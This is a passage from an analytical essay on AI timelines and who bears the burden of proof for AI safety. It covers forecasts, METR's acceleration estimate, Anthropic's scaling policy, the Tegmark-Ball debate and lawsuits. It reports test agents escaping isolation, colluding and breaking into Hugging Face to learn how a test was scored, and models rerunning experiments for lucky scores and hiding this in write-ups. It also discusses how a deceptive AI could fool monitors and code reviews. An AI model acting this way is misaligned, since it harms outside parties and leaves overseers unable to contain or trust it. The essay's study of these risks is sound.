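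In that range, a forecast of success within ten years needs evidence with a strength of between 17 and 107. That burden is real but ordinary, since a medical test that detects 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people provides evidence with a strength of 90. A forecast of success within the next year needs evidence about ten times as strong.

### What the years leave out

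Counting years ignores how much work goes into each one. Investment in AI has grown so fast that the next ten years could plausibly contain as much effort as the previous 70. If they do, and attempts are counted in units of an average past year's effort, then m is 70 instead of 10. The chance of success rises to 70/439, or 16 per cent, and evidence of only about 5 to 1 is enough for even odds. Davidson's best guess in 2021 was 8 per cent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent. The calendar version with N = 300 would have given about 4 per cent. His estimate was higher partly because he considered researchers' time and computing power as well as years.

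The formula also counts all failures equally, so a year in which AI made no progress has the same weight as one in which it matched people at recognising speech. This is deliberate, since a prior is supposed to leave out such details, but it means that nobody should rely on the prior alone. And the formula assumes that success will come eventually, so people who think human-level AI is impossible will reject it.

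### Choosing what to compare AI with

Each of these priors depends on a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar, and no fact about AI determines which class is correct. A forecaster who compares this century with all the others can start with a probability below one in 10 million, while one who compares AI with other ambitious research programmes might choose N = 100 and start at about one in 18 for the next decade.

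Karnofsky used this point in a 2022 message that the economist Tyler Cowen published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. He said that the methods based on general history were mainly meant to rebut "the idea that there's a giant burden of proof". They do rebut it, because one comparison can't justify demanding overwhelming evidence when equally reasonable comparisons require much less.

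He went further and said that specific arguments for a date later than 2100 were close to nonexistent, and that he did not see how anyone could put the chance this century below about a third. This is less convincing, because people who doubt that a technology is coming rarely write reports about which later century it will arrive in. A shortage of arguments for 2150 is therefore weak evidence about whether advanced AI will arrive by 2050.

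### Whether the probabilities are worth anything

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say that a forecaster can convince a sceptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a good forecasting record. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases, and no theory of it compares with the physics that astronomers use to estimate the risk from asteroids.

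A good forecasting record doesn't help either, because the usual scoring methods barely penalise people who overestimate rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

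Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric", because people use high risk estimates to justify restricting freedom, and those people must justify their estimates. This argument concerns the burden of proof for acting, which differs from the burden for believing, so it gives no reason to think that advanced AI is far away. Narayanan and Kapoor are much more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones than to estimates of the risk, because milestones arrive often enough to show who is good at predicting them, but they complain that forecasters choose milestones that mean too little. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

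A reader's comment beneath the essay points out that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities lets people be held to account for their forecasts. This works well for timelines, since a forecast for 2027 can soon be checked, but it works badly for extinction. For questions like extinction, Lohn (2026) suggests a compromise in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but analysts can use other tools for uncertainty that do not ask anyone for a probability.

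### Runaway improvement and stubborn priors

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the narrower claim that AI will improve itself so fast that it soon leaves humans far behind. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim whose defenders have not met their burden of proof. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and one slow step can hold up a process even if every other step speeds up. Both points count more against such rapid self-improvement than against AI reaching human level, so a person could accept all of Thorstad's case and still expect human-level AI soon.

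Structured debates have done little to bring the sides together. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", forecasters with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

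The same thing can happen with timelines as with the tournament's questions about extinction, even if everyone is rational. Suppose two people agree that the evidence for advanced AI within ten years has a strength of 37. If one started with N = 100 and the other with N = 1,000, they end up at 69 and 26 per cent. Arguing further about that evidence won't help, since they already agree about it. A second, independent piece of evidence just as strong would take them to 99 and 93 per cent. New results can therefore settle such a dispute, provided both people started with priors that evidence can realistically overcome.

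### How the older forecasts have fared

Karnofsky's 2021 figures and the forecasts he relied on are now out of date. A survey of AI researchers implied a chance of advanced AI of about 20 per cent by 2036 and 50 per cent by 2060. An estimate based on the cost of training a model as big as a human brain gave a 50 per cent chance by about 2055. None of these forecasts has been proved wrong, because the earliest date, 2036, is still ten years away, but forecasters have since mostly moved towards earlier dates.

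Even sceptics' timelines have shortened. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with a long timeline. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That is 15 years earlier than the median Karnofsky had to defend against charges of being wild, though the milestones differ slightly. Among those with short timelines, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030.

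Not everyone accepted that the burden had moved. When Toner argued in 2025 that forecasts now ran from about three to twenty years, a reader of Toner's newsletter objected that the burden "is still on people arguing for fast timelines". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay said that a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them, and that one had answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought that technologists might know equally little about physics.

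People who worry about AI also disagree among themselves. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* uses a definition of powerful AI precise enough to test, and gives Anthropic's prediction that it will arrive by early 2027 about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

The most closely watched short timeline is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a detailed story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The forecasters said that 2027 was the single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecasts often:

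- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.
- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. They later raised this to about 75 per cent.
- In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028.
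- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines only slightly.

Revising the dates both earlier and later is a good sign of honesty, but it also means that each date deserves limited trust. Still, a forecast of very fast progress that turned out to be two-thirds or three-quarters right was much more accurate than an expectation that little would happen.

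### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The biggest new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment.

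METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate based on an index of combined benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

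Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubling the pace of AI progress would require. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the training methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods must improve two to three times as fast for the pace to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.

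Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speed-up again, to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. The two figures are close, but Cotra calls her estimate of the requirement very uncertain, and people may overrate how much a tool helps them.

Cotra's calculation already includes the two obstacles that Thorstad stresses: ideas getting harder to find and a bottleneck (here, experiments). If METR is right, AI has sped up research despite these obstacles, though they could still stop the acceleration later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

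### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

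They used several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each gain in general ability | July or December 2027 |
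| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or METR's report, and an error in either would affect several rows at once. Ord and colleagues found the same problem of shared assumptions in safety arguments.

The last row has a further weakness. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI, but in August even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration that large by November. Suppose that in August there was a 10 per cent chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a better model would have given the acceleration a 30 per cent chance. Observing the acceleration would then raise the chance that the model is badly wrong to about 45 per cent. Lifland and colleagues discuss why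 the model failed but reach no firm conclusion. The model could as easily be too slow as too fast, so its failure is a reason to widen the range of dates in both directions.

### What AI still fails at

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do research without people. Epoch asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique as good as one that humans had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain after the testers adjusted for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

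Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or played this down. A laboratory that has to check every result saves less labour than its staff may think, so self-reported speed-ups call for caution. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human technique scored higher but still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call recent progress exceptionally fast.

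This doesn't contradict METR, because AI can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them. Nobody claimed that a superhuman AI researcher existed in October 2026, so the test mainly shows how much has to change by the end of 2027. The test also covered only one invention, so its result could be a poor guide to other problems.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a broader trial of AI on some of Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65 per cent on average. When an Epoch researcher had earlier tried to hand over his own job, AI failed every task, and he expected that to change only by the end of the decade. The two sets of tasks differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but AI has clearly improved.

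Some well-informed people remain unconvinced that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) made a sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR published its findings. His view deserves attention because he foresaw the fall in the cost of solar power and batteries.

### The burden on those who expect slow progress

A forecast that advanced AI is decades away is also a claim about the future, and history alone no longer justifies it. Suppose that what we know about AI's recent progress is ten times as likely if a superhuman AI researcher will arrive within ten years as if it won't. With N = 300, the chance of arrival within ten years then rises from 2.6 to 21 per cent on the calendar version of the years-of-effort prior, and from 16 to 65 per cent on the version that allows for growing effort. Someone who still puts the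 chance at 1 per cent needs either an N of around 10,000 or an explanation of why AI would be progressing like this if it were going to stall.

AI might be good at whatever benchmarks measure but much worse at choosing what to study, or the cost of experiments might soon limit progress however cheap labour becomes. These are specific, testable claims, and sceptics now have as much of a duty to support them as enthusiasts have to support theirs. In 2016 it was fair for sceptics to start by saying that short timelines sound like science fiction, but that is a weak argument now.

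A forecast that advanced AI will arrive in 2027 needs stronger evidence than a forecast that it will arrive within ten years, because its prior is much lower. If a tenth of the coming decade's effort falls in 2027, the chance of success that year starts at about 2 per cent. To raise that to an even chance, the evidence as a whole must be about 53 times as likely if AI succeeds that year as if it doesn't. Everything AI has achieved so far could conceivably amount to evidence that strong. But METR's public estimates range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and in Epoch's tests AI fell well short of doing research alone. The public evidence makes success in 2027 a serious possibility but does not establish that it is more likely than not.

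The private evidence may be stronger. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. Outsiders cannot fairly be required to produce data that only the company holds, any more than Ron Fouchier's critics could be required to produce his laboratory's accident records. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Experts who work for none of the developers could also review the evidence confidentially, so that competitors would not see it.

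## AI development: who must show that it is safe

People can roughly agree about when very capable AI will arrive and still disagree about who must show that it is safe. In late 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the transcript, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball guesses that by about 2030 an AI system will have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and be better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He has also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. Tegmark said he was worried regardless of whether it came in three years or ten. But Tegmark wants developers to prove that such a system is safe before they build it, while Ball thinks democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive".

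Lawmakers can also write a rule that applies only to systems above a stated level of ability, whatever the date. Such a rule restricts nobody until someone is about to build one of those systems. A person who expects that to happen in 2045 gives up little by accepting the rule now, just as biologists gave up little by renouncing mirror bacteria. They would give up more if the rule were badly written and also stopped useful systems developed before then.

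The arrival date of superintelligence matters more to people who want to wait for evidence of harm. Ball expects safety standards for general AI models to develop over the next decade or longer, as companies and courts learn from experience. Tegmark replied that superintelligence might arrive before those standards do. A short timeline is therefore a reason to doubt that evidence of harm will come in time, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

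### A prohibition with two conditions

Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published the Superintelligence Statement. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports developing it (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The head of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the statement, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

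This rule requires developers to prove safety, but even one who satisfied every scientist would still have to persuade the public. The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly thought that informed citizens should decide whether to accept the risks of recombinant DNA. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. Tegmark told Ball that 95 per cent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence, a figure that seems to include everyone who didn't support the status quo.

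The signatories did not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for its developers, so a consensus among them might lean towards going ahead. Critics made a similar complaint about the LHC. But if a few dissenters can prevent a consensus, no developer could meet the condition.

Ball objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that with any definition it would probably ban systems people want. Tegmark answered that the law needn't define it. He said regulators could list the outcomes that society won't accept, such as AI overthrowing the government or helping terrorists make biological weapons. Companies would then have to convince independent experts that their systems would not cause those outcomes.

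Tegmark's model for this is drug licensing, and his example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies, but the worldwide total was probably around 10,000. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the company for better evidence and never approved the drug. The true history supports Tegmark's argument better than his version does, since most victims lived in countries whose regulators had asked for less proof.

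### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In Tegmark's example of nuclear power, a company must show by calculation that a reactor's risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before building it. The government sets the standard, the company carries the burden of proof, and engineers can meet the standard with any design they choose.

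Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that all leading AI developers make a "strong argument" of this kind. For instance, a developer whose AI has wide access to sensitive systems should argue that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. While the AI is fairly weak, the developer may only need to show that it couldn't sabotage anything unnoticed. For a stronger AI, the developer would need other evidence, which might include limits on its access, staff review of its code, monitoring of its actions, and tests that show no tendency to deceive.

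These safeguards could all fail together if an AI system were trying to deceive its developers. It might behave well in tests, hide its actions from the monitors and write misleading code reviews. Physicists studying the risk from black holes did not have this problem, because black holes can't deceive people. Anthropic expects that AI may eventually do much of the research behind its own risk assessments, and wants analysts to consider whether the AI has tampered with the evidence.

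Someone also has to judge whether the arguments in a safety case are good enough. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally do this, but says there are no well-established organisations for reviewing its risk reports. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

### If-then commitments and the decision of May 2025

Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. This ties precautions to measured abilities instead of forecasts. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Some early supporters hoped these policies would do more than improve safeguards. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies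 and regulation* argues that they would make a pause more likely if developers couldn't put the safeguards in place quickly enough, but that they could not replace regulation.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. One threshold for the third level, ASL-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the stricter safeguards applied if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below, which put the burden of proof on the developer.

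The rule affected the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's previous model had been clearly below the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 did much better on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Nobody had shown that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed ASL-3 safeguards, so the company applied them as a precaution and kept the option of removing them later.

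The safeguards included software that screens users' requests and the model's answers, rewards for people who found ways around that software, and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic accepted moderately higher computing costs and the blocking of some harmless requests. It limited these drawbacks partly by starting to prepare before it knew whether the safeguards would be necessary.

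This graduated rule put the burden of proof on the developer, and it worked as intended. But the decision was only about which safeguards to use, and Anthropic released the model, so the case doesn't show what a company would do if the only adequate precaution were to wait.

Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high but could not make a good case that it was low. Laboratory studies take so long that developers release more powerful models before the results come in. By contrast, the bacteria used in recombinant DNA research stayed the same, so NIH could relax its rules as evidence accumulated.

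### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The earlier version committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The new version drops this commitment. It also drops a promise that, once AI could do the work of a junior researcher, the company would produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals.

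Anthropic kept its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over competitors and can't make a strong argument that the risk is under control.

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its tests could not show whether models had crossed the thresholds, so it had a weak case for persuading others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company could not provide the strictest safeguards alone, and the research organisation RAND thinks that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid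 slowing development*.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewriting, had once argued against placing a heavy burden of proof on people who expect advanced AI soon. Here he says that he and others overestimated how willing policymakers would be to assume that AI is "dangerous until proven safe". He expects a long "grey zone" in which developers can't show that the risk is low and nobody can show that it is high, and thinks a company that paused alone then would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm. He also says that the old policy put pressure on the company's risk assessments, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have meant stopping for years.

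The argument about rivals depends on what a pause would achieve. Suppose a careful developer has an even chance of building superintelligence first. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if it does and 10 per cent if a careless rival does, so the overall chance is 7.5 per cent. If the careful developer pauses and the rival doesn't, the chance rises to 10 per cent. But if the pause persuades governments to slow everyone down, the chance might fall to 2 per cent. Pausing is then safer if it has more than about a 31 per cent chance of persuading them. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a careful competitor makes its rivals hurry. Karnofsky presumably thinks the true chance of persuading governments is lower. He may be right, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

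Critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says people had relied on the commitment and only "statements of intent" remain. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but should never have published it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never believed in the policy.

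Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, point out that from its second version the commitment allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. They disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic is "grading its own homework".

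The evidence was inconclusive in both May 2025 and February 2026, but Anthropic drew opposite conclusions about how to act. The main difference was that the ASL-3 safeguards were manageable, whereas a pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers. A company that voluntarily accepts the burden of proof can abandon it when it becomes too demanding. Anthropic had revised its policy three more times by the end of May 2026, according to its list of versions.

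The standard for advanced systems may already apply. In the February version, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. METR's October estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled uses a different baseline, so it doesn't prove that the company has reached its threshold, but the estimate is close enough to the threshold that outsiders should ask for the argument.

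### What the law requires developers to show

According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund write that SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and that companies following the European code must produce safety and security reports.

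California and New York impose something closer to a burden of production than a burden of proof. Developers must explain how they handle catastrophic risks, but they don't need officials' approval to release a model. Companies that sign the European code accept a heavier burden, because they agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to go ahead only if a model meets their criteria. But they write those criteria themselves. Signing is voluntary, though the AI Act's underlying duties to assess and reduce serious risks are binding.

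An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing, created an oversight board and made developers legally liable (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Published frameworks are useful because outsiders can compare what a company does with what it said it would do, and can see when it changes its commitments. But a law that requires a framework doesn't necessarily require a strict one, and Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause without giving up its published framework.

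### The cost of delay

Ball's case against making developers prove safety starts with what people would lose from delay. Suppose advanced AI would add $10 trillion a year to the world economy and save six million lives a year, worth another $30 trillion at the earlier value of $5 million per life. A one-year delay would then cost $40 trillion. At the same value per life, the loss of everyone alive would cost $40,000 trillion, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 1,000.

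Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent. At that probability, even a delay that removed the whole risk would not be worthwhile. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90 per cent if nobody regulates it, so by his estimate a year of research would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only slightly.

Neither number is strong evidence. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Ball later wrote that he had made his up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark based his on a study of one popular plan for controlling superintelligence, which failed 92 per cent of the time in his team's most optimistic scenario. Other plans might fail less often.

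Tegmark also thinks most of the benefits don't require superintelligence. Developers could keep building tools that people can control, such as self-driving cars and software that predicts the shapes of proteins, while they worked out how to control something more powerful. If so, the cost of delay is much lower than $40 trillion. Ball doubts that a law could neatly separate such tools from superintelligence.

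### Rivals and general-purpose technology

Ball also objected that other countries would continue while America slowed down. Tegmark replied that China's leaders want to stay in power, so they wouldn't let a company build something that might overthrow them. His main evidence was Elon Musk's story about a 2023 meeting with Chinese officials, which is too little to justify a confident prediction. A national law would solve the problem of rivals continuing among American companies, which no company can do alone, but not among countries.

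Another objection is that nobody can prove a negative. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to show that turbine blades and other parts meet technical standards, not to prove that a plane will never crash. A general AI system has too many uses for anyone to write a complete list of such standards. Ball fears that a regulator would end up with sweeping powers, and that unions and established businesses would use the regulator to block good systems that threatened jobs.

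This is a strong objection to making developers prove that AI is safe in every way, but a weaker one to Tegmark's proposal to start with a single requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its system won't overthrow the government. Ball said he wouldn't be very worried about the results if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each model was likely to take over the world, although he wouldn't support such a law. By then their disagreement had narrowed to whether a regulator could keep to that one question. Neither resolved the harder problem that nobody has a reliable way to calculate the probability of a takeover.

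Ball also argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would therefore probably make an exception for an approved group, which might become a dangerous monopoly. Critics of the geoengineering rules similarly objected to needing evidence that only deployment could supply. Researchers can learn something from weaker systems, but they can't be sure the lessons will apply to stronger ones.

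### Who owes the public a justification

Some people think the burden of proof should fall on anyone who wants to regulate, however large the feared harm. Laws rest on the threat of force, and many liberal philosophers hold that a state may coerce people only for reasons they could reasonably accept. Ball said every top-down system of regulation carries "a high burden of proof", though he allowed that it can be met. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to justify restrictions.

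Bareis and colleagues provide some support for this view. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims, backed by little evidence, about futures that nobody can prove or disprove. But they searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, so they left out company reports, most of the informal debate and anything published since. The weakness of many papers also doesn't refute the good ones, and under a two-step rule the objector needs only one coherent account.

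The principle of public justification also applies to developers. Someone who builds a system that might kill everyone exposes billions of people to a risk they haven't accepted, and many of them could reasonably ask for an explanation. Ball partly concedes this. He prefers to let people sue after they suffer harm, but he agrees that lawsuits don't help if everyone is dead, and that no company could pay $100 trillion for a pandemic. So the presumption against coercion is a good reason to keep restrictions narrow, but it doesn't justify leaving the most extreme risks to the courts.

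### The lawsuits of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, before any such catastrophe had occurred, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs cite cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, along with the companies' own statements that AI could someday destroy humanity (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

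These plaintiffs have avoided several problems that defeated the LHC's opponents. The companies do business in California and have no treaty immunity. They also control the development themselves, so an order against them would stop it.

The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and of AI that improves itself. They will have to show that these practices break an existing law, and evidence of danger alone will not be enough. Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property because of the practice. A judge could therefore dismiss the case without considering whether AI is safe, as Judge Gillmor did in the Hawaii case over the LHC. No court had ruled when Bot Mutiny published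 its report.

California sued OpenAI four days later over a past incident. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that the state blames inadequate safeguards for a break-in by OpenAI's agents that July, which it considers foreseeable. The suit is much closer to an ordinary negligence case, and to the kind of regulation Ball favours, and the state can win it without proving anything about extinction.

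### Whether the Hugging Face break-in changes the burden

The agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

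Unlike the woman who went to court in Germany over the LHC, people who worry about losing control of AI can point to an actual case in which agents escaped their limits, worked together and harmed an outside company, Hugging Face. That case more than meets the burden of production for the claim that developers can't reliably contain their agents. The agents were taking a hacking test, which makes it less surprising that they hacked something, but Hugging Face wasn't part of the test.

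The break-in is weaker evidence about extinction. An objector still has to explain how agents pursuing a better score, or later agents with more ambitious aims, could defeat every attempt to stop them. Ball said in the debate, before the break-in, that he had seen no persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction. But under the German standard, objectors didn't need evidence for every step, only a conceivable link argued at an adequate technical level. Objectors to AI can probably meet that standard, especially since several of the companies' own leaders describe the danger as real.

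Meeting the burden of production doesn't establish that the danger is large. Suppose the break-in is five times as likely in a world where developers will lose control of advanced AI as in one where they won't. Someone who had put the chance of losing control at 10 per cent should raise it to about 36 per cent, while someone who had put it at 0.01 per cent should raise it only to 0.05 per cent. Despite their different estimates, both should still expect the developers to answer.

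### Applying the five rules to AI

AI has no natural analogue as good as the white dwarfs were for the LHC. Ball compared it to other general-purpose technologies. He said that they all help to improve themselves, as when people use iron to make better iron or computers to make better computers, and that no such loop has ever run out of control. Tegmark answered that humans had always been part of the loop and had set its pace. This difference is crucial, as was the difference in speed between natural and artificial black holes, and nobody has found a case in nature that removes it.

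Developers can test for some of AI's dangers in steps. They can measure whether each new model gives more help with weapons than the last, so a graduated rule suits that danger, even though the results are often ambiguous. Tests for loss of control are less reliable, because a weak model may behave well only because it lacks the ability to misbehave successfully, and a stronger one may detect that it is being tested. The final test would be to give a capable model a real chance to escape control, and as with contagious flu strains, nobody can run that test safely.

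The rule that objectors must prove danger is close to current American practice. It works fairly well for ordinary harms, since victims can sue and companies can learn from their mistakes. For an AI takeover, conclusive proof of danger would come too late. The expected-cost rule can't replace it yet, because Ball's and Tegmark's estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000 and neither has a solid basis.

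A two-step rule, in which objectors first support their account of the danger and developers then answer it, fits the present situation better. Objectors have described how developers could lose control, and an incident now supports part of that account, so developers should have to respond with a safety case. The required case could be stronger for systems that are better at the dangerous tasks, with uncertainty counting against the developer, as it did in May 2025.

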